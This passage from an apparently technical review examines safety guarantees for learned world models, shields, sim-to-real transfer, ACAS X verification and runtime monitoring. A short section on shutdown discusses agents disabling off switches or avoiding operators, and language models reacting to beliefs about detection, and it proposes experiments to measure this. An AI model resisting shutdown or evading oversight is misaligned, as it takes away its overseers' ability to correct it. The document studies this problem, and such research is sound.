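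Replanning is a more plausible explanation. Dream-MPC could observe the real outcome after each decision and adjust its plan, whereas RP1 carried out its plans without such corrections. Dream-MPC's world model also kept learning from the planner's runs, so if the planner acted on a wrong prediction, the real result soon entered the training data. RP1's world model learned only from a fixed set of recordings until Sommer and Schilling made the same kind of correction once, by adding the planner's own runs.

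The tasks also differ in how much a small prediction error matters. A small error in the position of a pendulum usually has a small effect at first, but a small error in the position of a gripper can decide whether it holds the cube. Dream-MPC also searched very little, with five candidates and one adjustment each. In a comparison on the same task, this version scored an average of 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the planner was not finding many ways to score highly, either in reality or only in the model.

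No experiment has tested these explanations separately by changing one factor at a time on the same task. Spieler and Behnke's results on a harder task, making a simulated dog run, suggest that the small gap on the pendulum is not typical. On the dog task, the established planner TD-MPC2 overestimated its future returns early in training and underestimated them at the end.

### Limits on predicted cost

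A robot arm that misses a cube loses reward but doesn't necessarily break a safety rule. Benchmarks for safe learning therefore record unsafe behavior separately from reward, for example by counting the steps a robot spends in a hazardous area.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned world model to keep such costs low. In one version, the agent samples several hundred action sequences, and the model predicts each one's reward and cost over 15 steps. The agent scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode, discards the sequences above a limit, and looks for the highest reward among the rest. If too few sequences meet the limit, it looks for the lowest cost instead. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) similarly defines its permitted plans as those whose predicted cost is below a threshold.

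SafeDreamer limits the cost its model predicts, but has no theorem connecting that limit to cost in the real environment. If the model underestimates a plan's danger, the plan can pass the check. One version partly compensates by penalizing predicted cost more heavily, but only after real episodes have been too costly.

Huang and colleagues measured the real costs on three driving tasks. They used a version that trains a policy inside the world model and then acts without planning at each step.

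| Task | What counts as a cost | SafeDreamer, average per episode | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | A wheel skids | 0.04 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | Contact with barriers or fences | 0.43 | 56 |
| MetaDrive | A collision or leaving the road | 2.2 | 14 |

In the first two tasks, the comparison method was DreamerV3, which learns in a similar way but ignores cost. SafeDreamer had far lower cost and modestly lower reward, earning 763 against DreamerV3's 775 in Car-Racing and 25 against 32 in FormulaOne. In MetaDrive, the comparison method was a policy trained without a world model.

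These are still not zero. The MetaDrive car reached its destination in all ten tests, but it averaged about two steps per episode in a collision or off the road, even though it had trained on the same road. Ten tests are also too few to establish a low accident rate. Even with no accidents in all ten, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an accident would have been about 26% per episode.

The planning version also shows why a zero-cost limit is hard to use with a learned model. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for tasks with camera images because the model could predict a small cost even in a safe state. With a limit of 0, the planner might have rejected every plan. The higher limit allows for a model that overestimates cost but does not protect against one that underestimates it.

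Huang and colleagues varied the quality of the model in some of their tests. World models of this type normally learn to reconstruct the camera image from their internal state. When this training was removed, violations on one navigation task did not fall. On a harder task, enlarging the internal state reduced violations further. Better models therefore seem to lead to fewer violations, but these tests changed the model's design and did not relate a measured one-step error to the number of violations.

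### A shield that simulates the future

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a guarantee and tests the method on Atari games. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends it to simulated robots with continuous movement.

Before the agent acts, the shield uses the world model to simulate 512 futures and estimates the proportion that stay safe over the next 30 steps. If at least 99% are safe, the agent takes its intended action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimize cost takes over. The requirement is only a 90% chance of staying safe, but the threshold is nine percentage points higher to allow for error in the estimate. By the theorem, the estimate is within nine points of the true value with 99% confidence.

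The theorem requires a very accurate model. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions must be at most

ε² / (2n²)

where ε is the allowance for error and n is the number of steps. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.0000045, which implies a total variation distance of at most 0.0015. Over 30 steps, errors of that size can change the risk by up to 4.5 points, which uses half the allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, which may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space. They don't report how accurate their trained model was.

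The other half of the allowance is for sampling error, and here the settings fall short of the theorem. The number of simulated futures has to be at least

(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. For δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,309 futures, but the experiments used 512. That would be enough with a perfect model, which needs only 328. And when the shield intervenes, safety depends on the backup policy, which is itself still learning during training.

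Goodall and Belardinelli tested three versions of the shield, which differ in how they teach the agent to avoid danger by itself. They compared these with DreamerV3 trained with an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior.

| Task | Training frames | Violations with a shield | Violations without | Return with a shield | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
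| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |

The shields prevented about 40% to 60% of the violations. They reduced return slightly on the first task and greatly on the other two. Even with a shield, an agent still broke the rule more than 9,000 times, so it was not safe in the ordinary sense.

These totals don't directly contradict the guarantee, which allows up to a 10% chance of a violation within each 30-step window. On PointGoal1, the best version broke the rule in 0.94% of frames. If those frames were evenly spaced, about 28% of 30-frame windows would contain one. If the agent spent at least three frames in a hazard each time it entered one, 10% of windows or fewer would contain a violation. The totals also include early training, when the model was least accurate. To test the guarantee, researchers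 would need to count how often a violation followed an action the shield had approved.

Robust shields don't rely on a single learned model in this way, but they need samples of every action in every state, which is impractical with camera images.

### Ensembles, penalties and horizons

Designers often try to prevent exploitation by penalizing plans whose results the model is unsure about. Dream-MPC does this with an ensemble of critics, each of which predicts a future return. From the score of each plan, it subtracts a small multiple of

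average prediction × standard deviation of the predictions

The effect on reward was mixed. With Dream-MPC's best policy, the penalty raised average scores on three of four test tasks, but the gains of 1% to 3% were smaller than the variation between runs. On the fourth task, pressing a button, the success rate was 67% with the penalty and 100% without it. When Spieler and Behnke added the same penalty to TD-MPC2, performance fell in all three groups of tasks. The penalty was more useful when the agent also used the planner during training.

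The formula could even backfire in a safety task. If the predicted returns are negative, perhaps because accidents have large negative rewards, then their average and the whole product are negative too. Subtracting the product raises the plan's score, so the planner would favor the plans it is least sure about.

The critics' disagreement does carry useful information. In the simulated dog task, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the critics' actual errors, at 0.46 to 0.68. These results concern reward, and Spieler and Behnke did not measure violations.

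The safety experiments also don't isolate the effect of an ensemble. On two navigation tasks, SafeDreamer earned more reward at lower cost than a method with an ensemble of eight world models, but the two methods differ in many other ways. How an agent combines the predictions matters too. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield uses two critics to estimate costs beyond the simulated steps and takes the lower estimate, which would be cautious for reward but makes plans look safer when applied to cost.

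A penalty on uncertain returns is also a weak way to enforce a constraint, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose four models predict that a plan has a safety cost of 0 and a fifth predicts a cost of 10. The average is 2, so a planner that limits the average cost to 2 would allow the plan. A penalty for disagreement would lower the plan's score, but it might still score highest. A planner that applied the limit to the highest prediction would reject it. None of these experiments counts violations both with and without such a rule.

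The best evidence on planning horizons comes from a planner with a perfect model. Huang and colleagues gave one planner the simulator in place of a learned model, but it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate costs beyond that. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to the short horizon, although this planner also considered fewer action sequences than SafeDreamer's. The result is consistent with the earlier example of a car whose planning horizon is shorter than its braking time.

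Spieler and Behnke found that longer planning horizons sometimes increased reward and sometimes reduced it. They suspect that the model becomes unreliable when a plan extends beyond the horizon used in training. A critic that estimates later costs, like SafeDreamer's, can let the agent account for them without a longer simulation. The agent then depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic's training data may contain few examples of the danger.

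### No test of shutdown

None of these experiments includes an off switch, so they provide no evidence about how errors in a learned world model affect corrigibility. In the closest experiments, which used simpler settings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty about its reward, and Xu and colleagues varied what language models believed about detection. Neither group tested whether an agent would accept shutdown while varying the accuracy of a learned transition function.

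Such an experiment would be easy to set up in a simulator. Researchers could train several world models to different levels of accuracy, give each planner the same task and a working off switch, and count how often it disables the switch or avoids the operator. They would have to count this separately from reward because a robot can start bypassing its switch with little loss of return, as in the off-switch game.

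## Trials on physical robots

In most experiments so far, researchers used a simulator in place of the real world, so they knew the environment's rules exactly. Nobody has such a complete description of a floor, a motor or a camera. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and on physical hardware. One of the clearest tests of whether a formal guarantee holds despite this gap involved a small racing car.

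### A verified racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer the car around right-angled corners in a hallway at up to 2.4 meters per second. Each network's only input was a set of distances measured by lidar, a sensor that uses laser beams. The researchers then used a tool called Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimeters from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimeter range. Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve networks that later ran on the car, and ran out of time or crashed on the other five.

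The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but it had reflective surfaces. The controllers were neural networks trained with the DDPG and TD3 algorithms. Ivanov and colleagues drove the car with each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
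|---|---|---|
| Verified, TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified, DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified, TD3 (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Not verified, DDPG (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Controllers with a safety proof crashed the car in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. The proof guaranteed a 30-centimeter margin, so the car may have violated that margin more often than it crashed.

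The physical car crashed because of its lidar. In the model, every ray returns the distance to the wall it hits, but a reflected ray makes it look as if there is no obstacle in that direction. This occasionally happened even when the surfaces were covered. When Ivanov and colleagues deleted five of the simulated car's rays near the corner, it crashed in much the same way. They could not train a controller that tolerated the missing rays.

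"Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network ..." describes verification as strongly correlated with safe behavior when the lidar model is accurate. But with reflective surfaces covered, the unverified controllers were about as safe as the verified ones, completing 45 of 50 runs safely compared with 64 of 70. With the surfaces uncovered, the algorithm used to train a controller predicted crashes much better than whether the controller had been verified. The difficulty of the proof was also informative. Verisig, the verification tool, had to split the starting range into pieces 0.2 centimeters wide for the two verified DDPG controllers, but 0.5 centimeters was enough for the verified TD3 controllers. A network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its input.

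### Where the gap comes from

The racing car's main error was in its sensor readings, which reflections had made false. Although the car moved roughly as predicted for each steering command, the network chose those commands from the false readings. In a partially observable MDP, reflections belong in the observation probabilities, which are separate from the transition function. A robust MDP with a wide set of transition functions would therefore not have covered them.

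Other parts of the gap do concern the dynamics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) lists mismatches in actuators, contacts and delays, as well as in camera images. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) also lists motors that reach their limits and low-level controllers that the planner's model leaves out.

A transition function can represent contact, but it has to be very precise. A foot that lands a few millimeters short of a step may slip off, so a tiny error in position can greatly change the next state.

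The world model can account for delay only if its state includes the commands that have not yet taken effect. At 2.4 meters per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, the car travels 24 centimeters before it responds to a command.

A world model needs a variable for the condition of parts that wear. Without one, a model fitted to a new robot gradually becomes wrong as the robot wears, and old data make the error harder to notice.

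### Adding the measured gap to the model

Designers can measure how wrong a model is and include that error in the proof. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a quadruped and for the small robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modeled both as a unicycle that moves forward and turns exactly as commanded. They then sent a robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its next position and heading with the model's prediction. They took the largest error in N measurements as a bound, r, and added a random disturbance of up to r to every step of the model.

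The bound r is too small only if the measurements missed the largest errors. If a fraction ε of all errors is larger than some value, the chance that N independent measurements all fall at or below that value is (1−ε)ᴺ. For 600 measurements and ε = 0.005, this is 4.9%. So with 95% confidence, r covers at least 99.5% of the Robotarium's one-step errors. The quadruped had only 100 measurements, so at the same confidence r covers at least 97% of its errors.

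Akella and colleagues then searched for controllers that reached their goal without a collision in at least 99% of random scenarios in the disturbed model. They ran the chosen controllers on the hardware without further tuning. The Robotarium completed 40 randomized runs and the quadruped 10, with no failures.

The results are encouraging, but the proof does not establish a 99% success rate on hardware. The bound covers a single step, and a run could last 200. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of an error larger than r, the chance of at least one such error in 200 steps is 63%. At the quadruped's rate of 3%, it is over 99%. One such error may not cause a crash, but the verified model doesn't include it. Bounding the chance of a larger error at 1% per run would take about 60,000 measurements.

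The disturbances in the model were also random, but a real robot might always drift to the left. Without correction, a steady error of r in one direction puts a robot 200r off course after 200 steps, while independent random errors of up to r typically add up to only about 6r in any one direction. A robust planner would have to allow for the steady drift.

While it runs, Yoon and Kim's controller compares each predicted state with the measured one and keeps a larger distance from obstacles as the error grows. Their theorem assumes that the mismatch between the model and the world doesn't increase within the planning horizon, so a robot driving from a dry floor onto ice keeps the larger distance only after it has started to slip. They tested the method only in simulation, on a point mass and a two-joint arm.

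### Safety filters on hardware

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which gives every state x a number h(x) that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter changes the planned action as little as possible while making sure that

h(next state) ≥ (1−α) · h(current state)

for some α between 0 and 1. If h starts above zero, it can shrink toward zero but never cross it. The filter uses a model to predict the next state, however, so near the edge of the safe set even a small unexpected push can make h negative.

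*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a test of safety filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to cross a three-meter course with a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently failed because the slope pushed it sideways out of the safe set. With a second filter, built from 5,000 steps of disturbances recorded on the course, it succeeded in four of five runs. The improvement is clearer than the remaining risk, since one failure in five runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 66%. The disturbance data also came from the same ramp as the test, so the guarantee would need new data for a different ramp.

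A learned barrier function can prevent collisions even when its guarantee no longer holds. *ORN-CBF* (2025) and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) both describe trials of filters trained on synthetic data, run on a ground robot in ten random obstacle layouts per method. The robot completed all ten layouts with either of two learned filters, and seven with the best planner that had no filter. But the barrier function's value, h, sometimes fell slightly below zero, probably because of model error and measurement noise. The proof does not cover states where h is negative. The robot still avoided collisions because the designers had made the obstacles slightly larger in its map than in reality.

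Predictive control looks further ahead than a barrier filter but usually reacts more slowly. *Layered Safety* (2026) compared the two on a Go2 that had to avoid one, two or three dodgeballs rolled toward it. The predictive filter failed because it updated its commands too rarely. The barrier filter failed because it didn't look far enough ahead and its model left out the limits on the robot's commands, so it could rely on a maneuver the robot couldn't perform. A controller that combined the two had the highest success rate for each number of balls.

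### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different values for properties such as friction, mass and delay, in the hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work in reality. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers were already adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995. Recent methods vary the simulator's physical parameters directly, and one trained a robot hand that could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

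Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyze when domain randomization works. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs, one of which is chosen at random at the start of each episode. The policy isn't given the identity of the MDP, but it can use the history so far to adapt, for example by estimating the friction from the first few slips. They measure the policy's performance by the total reward it loses over H steps, compared with the best policy for the real environment.

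If the set is finite and its members differ clearly enough, the loss over a run of H steps grows no faster than (log H)³. Without clear differences, or for suitably smooth infinite sets, it grows roughly with √H, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. For example, ignoring constants, the average loss is 0.1 per step over 100 steps and 0.01 over 10,000.

These results again assume realizability, meaning that the real environment is in the set. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Without this second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two identical-looking bridges, one of which will collapse. Memory doesn't help, because the robot learns which bridge was unsafe only by falling. The second assumption suits a robot arm that can return to any position,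 but it excludes permanent damage, which is what most safety guarantees are about.

Chen and colleagues study reward, not constraints. For constraints, domain randomization usually limits the average cost across the simulators, so low costs in some can hide high costs in others. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can fail even when every simulator is almost right. Suppose an action earns reward but causes damage with probability 0.51 in every simulator, and the alternative does so with probability 0.50. If the limit is 0.51, training chooses the first action. If both real probabilities are 0.01 higher, the first action breaks the limit and the alternative meets it. The violation is only as large as the model's error, but it can occur however small that error is, because training chooses an action that is already at the limit.

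### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues address this with a bound on the real cost, which (with h as the effective horizon) has the form

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (h−1) · L · average one-step gap

Wasserstein distance measures the gap between the simulator and the robot. It is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This suits robots better than total variation distance. If a simulator predicts a position of 1.000 meters and the robot always ends up at 1.001, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 meters. L limits how much the future cost can change per unit of distance. It can be very large near contacts, where a few millimeters determine whether a robot falls.

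Neither L nor the gap is known before deployment. The method therefore runs each action in several randomized simulators and adds to the cost a penalty of λ times the variance of their predicted next states. The real robot is guaranteed to stay within the limit if this penalty is at least as large as the corresponding term in the bound. But the simulators can make similar predictions that are all wrong, as Cao and Bansal's ensemble did for the slippery zone. The analysis of the penalty by As and colleagues therefore includes a separate term for the distance between reality and the simulators, which the variance cannot measure.

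The hardware tests used a small race car, with five trials per policy, and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten. The Go1 had a limit on how much time its joints could spend in the outer quarter of their range. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. The penalized policies met it in reality and performed about as well or better. The Go1 finished every trial without falling when it used them, compared with 12% of trials when it used another robust method at its default settings.

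The theorem only partly explains the results, because As and colleagues chose λ using measurements from the real robots. They started with a large value, and the first deployments were already safe. They then lowered λ until the measured cost was close to the limit.

In a simulated test, the race car was trained with a simple model and evaluated with one that included tire forces and detailed motor dynamics. Widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe, probably because no throttle setting can reproduce a sliding tire.

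### A guarantee for the training process

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an initially safe policy is likely to stay nearly safe through every training update. The size of any violation depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes. In randomized simulators, they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. They then transferred the policies to hardware without further training.

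The theorem covers only the environment that produces the training episodes, which here was the simulator. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their training did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the required number of episodes. The required number grows slightly faster than the number of parameters in the policy. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient samples of size at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the theorem requires about 350 million episodes per update.

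Discounting weakens the guarantee further. Training directly on the probability of a violation tended to stall, so the researchers limited a discounted total cost instead. Meeting this limit also limits the probability of a violation, but less tightly when the effective horizon is shorter than the episode. Their episodes had 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 decisions per second). With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula guarantees only that the probability of a violation stays below about 30% when the intended limit is 1%. Designers can correct for this with a stricter cost limit, which makes the policy more cautious.

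In simulation, the method broke the constraints much less often than PPO, a standard training algorithm. On hardware, the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The main text shows the hardware results in photographs and videos but doesn't give a count of runs or failures, so readers can't use them to estimate how often the robots would fail.

### What a set of real runs can prove

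Counting failures gives a guarantee without a world model. If a robot fails with probability p per run, the chance of no failures in N independent runs is (1−p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence, ten runs without a failure, as on Akella and colleagues' quadruped, only rule out rates above 26%, and the 40 runs on the Robotarium rule out rates above about 7%.

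The designers have to fix the controller and the number of runs in advance. With one failure, they would need about 473 runs to support the same 1% limit. If they restart the count after each failure, a robot that fails in exactly 1% of runs will eventually complete 300 runs in a row without failing, after about 1,940 runs on average. Testing many controllers causes a similar problem. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers in simulation. If ten controllers each had a 1% failure rate, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed a 300-run test by luck. A fresh test of the chosen controller solves this problem, and Akella and colleagues evaluated their final controllers in 20,000 further simulated scenarios.

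The result also applies only to the conditions tested. However many runs were done with the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, they would not have shown how often the verified DDPG controllers crash when those surfaces are uncovered.

Physical trials take too long to rule out rare failures. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure, which is almost a year of continuous operation if each run lasts ten seconds. By then, wear would probably have changed the robot.

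Trials of a new policy can also be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid such trials by testing the new policy on data from an old one that is already operating safely. Suppose the old policy takes a shortcut in 10% of runs and the new one would take it in 20%. Each recorded run with the shortcut then counts twice, and each run without it counts 0.89 times. If 10 of 1,000 recorded runs each caused one unit of damage, all on the shortcut, the old policy's average damage is 0.01 and the estimate for the new policy is 0.02. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence limit on its average damage is below the permitted level.

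This guarantee holds no matter how bad the simulator that trained the new policy is. With a bad simulator, more policies fail the test or need more data to pass. The method also covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing a total error probability among the tests. In the simplest version, with a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

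The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the weights multiply over a run. If the robot takes the shortcut at all ten opportunities in a run, that run counts 1,024 times. The guarantee assumes a known upper limit on these weights, and the method cuts off any that exceed it, which can make the new policy look safer than it is. Data from the old policy also can't show what happens after an action that policy never takes. If the old policy always drives slowly, for example, its data provide no evidence about how well the robot brakes at high speed.

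## Verified systems in use

Physical trials take too long to rule out rare failures, so engineers sometimes add proofs when a failure would be disastrous. The clearest case involving a planner is ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to succeed TCAS II, which certain commercial aircraft have had to carry since 1993.

### A proof about ACAS X

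ACAS X gives pilots only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small one for disturbing the pilot. They solved the MDP in advance and stored the results as a table of scores. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries, adjusts the scores for factors such as nearby ground, and picks the advisory with the highest score.

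The table has over 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore built a second model, in which aircraft move continuously instead of between grid points. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the relative positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the theorem compactly, with L for "the encounter is in the safe region of this advisory":

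(init ∧ L) → [ ((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)* ] nocol

In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and both aircraft move. If the first advisory is safe, the aircraft do not collide, however many times the cycle repeats.

The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. In the proof, the pilot's aircraft can change its climb rate but can't turn. A version that allows for delayed reactions assumes that the pilot starts to comply within a fixed time, normally five seconds, and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. These pilot figures come from the design work behind the table, so if real pilots are slower, the table and the proof could both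 be wrong in the same way, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### Where the advice was safe

Jeannin and colleagues first compared the safe regions with the table's advice in 4,461,600 head-on encounters, assuming that pilots react immediately. The advice failed this comparison in 44,306 encounters, or about 1%. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

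In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the team then checked all 648.6 billion grid points of a newer table. With a three-second reaction time, the table's advisory failed the test at 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory would have passed, so it is not a safety rate.

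In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If nobody intervenes, they cross in altitude while still well apart horizontally, then pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass with a vertical gap of only 67 feet. Jeannin and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve. The table came from a planner that had optimized against a flawed model, and checking it against a different model exposed the flaw before deployment. The developers' own simulations had independently found some problems of this kind.

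Many of the 15.2 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The test required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In a longer 2017 paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed one follow-up advisory. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of the grid points), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. At about another 2% of the grid points, no available advisory passed the test. Some of those points may still be safe, because the test is stricter than necessary.

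The 2017 paper describes the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison covers only the grid points, and between them interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best at any surrounding point. It also leaves out sensor errors and ACAS X's in-flight adjustments. It therefore shows only that the table's advice is provably safe at most of the grid points, for straight-line encounters with perfect sensing and a compliant pilot.

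### Outside the assumptions

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replace the assumption that the intruder flies straight with a game in which it may maneuver in the worst possible way, much like the adversary in a robust MDP. They prove that if the encounter starts in a suitable region, the pilot always has some maneuver that prevents a collision. The proof still requires a limit on the intruder's acceleration, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more maneuverable aircraft.

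The low-altitude collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner equipped with TCAS II near Washington in January 2025 involved a different kind of assumption. According to Wagner's 2026 presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the airliner's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to maneuver. TCAS II worked as designed, because it withholds such instructions from descending aircraft below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts.

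ACAS Xa, the version for commercial airplanes, has FAA-approved standards and the same altitude cutoffs. In the 2015 proof, issuing no advisory counts as safe only if a safe advisory can follow one second later. Below the cutoff, the system can't issue one, so the proof doesn't apply there. Wagner reports that lowering the cutoff to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90% in simulations of the accident. The NTSB has also recommended requiring a helicopter version in some of the busiest US airspace once that version's standard is published.

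### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Ordinary server software runs in a simpler environment than an aircraft does, and its developers can read documentation on how that environment behaves. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but code review and testing still found 16 bugs.

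| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The server assumed that the network never loses or duplicates messages |
| Specification | 2 | The proof didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for such bugs in the verified systems and found none, so the proofs clearly helped. But the 11 interface bugs all arose because something outside the proof didn't behave as the verified code assumed, and nine could crash or hang a server. The interface and other connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, compared with tens of thousands for each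 whole system.

Some of the false assumptions were elementary. Chapar sent its updates over UDP, a protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery, so a single lost message could hide an update permanently. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi's proof also didn't cover memory use, and code generated from the verified source ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

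For planners, the study offers some evidence of how often a proof's premises fail even when experts choose them and the facts are available, but three prototypes are too few to give a reliable rate. The study also doesn't cover the effect of optimization, because a server handles whatever requests arrive, whereas a planner may exploit errors in its model. One of Verdi's bugs is a closer parallel. It let a client add extra commands to a request by putting a line break in the right place. Ordinary users would rarely do this by accident, but an attacker searching for a weakness could find it.

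Two of the testing methods that Fonseca and colleagues used would also work for planners. One violates the proof's assumptions, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting disk writes. Their toolkit, which includes such tests, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The other method breaks the program and checks whether the proof fails. When they changed seven lines to disable IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests, the program still passed verification, which exposed the gap in its specification. Designers of a corrigible planner could similarly disconnect the off switch in the formal environment and check whether their proof still passes.

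### Checking the model during operation

Tests before deployment can't detect changes that happen later, so a deployed system has to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold. Zou adds that it must also work out what any change means for safety. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the safety proof.

The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f into the tank. If the tank holds at most m liters, the proof requires f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so that the tank does not overflow before the next measurement.

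An alarm that sounds when the tank overflows would be too late. ModelPlex instead takes each pair of successive measurements and asks whether any run of the verified model could lead from the first to the second. A theorem prover reduces this question to simple arithmetic before deployment. For the tank, with x′ as the new level and t as the time since the last measurement, the conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x′ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x′ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

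The proof covers that step when the measurements satisfy these conditions. In practice, the second condition needs some tolerance because real water never matches the equation exactly.

ModelPlex's three monitors include a controller monitor and a model monitor. Suppose the tank holds 100 liters, the level is 99.5 and the controller runs every two seconds. The controller monitor rejects any flow above 0.25 liters per second, which would overfill the tank before the next run, and substitutes an action that the proof covers. This lets designers use a controller they can't verify, such as a neural network. The model monitor compares predictions with results. If the chosen flow was 0.1, the next reading should be 99.7, so a reading of 99.9 means water is entering from a source the model doesn't include.

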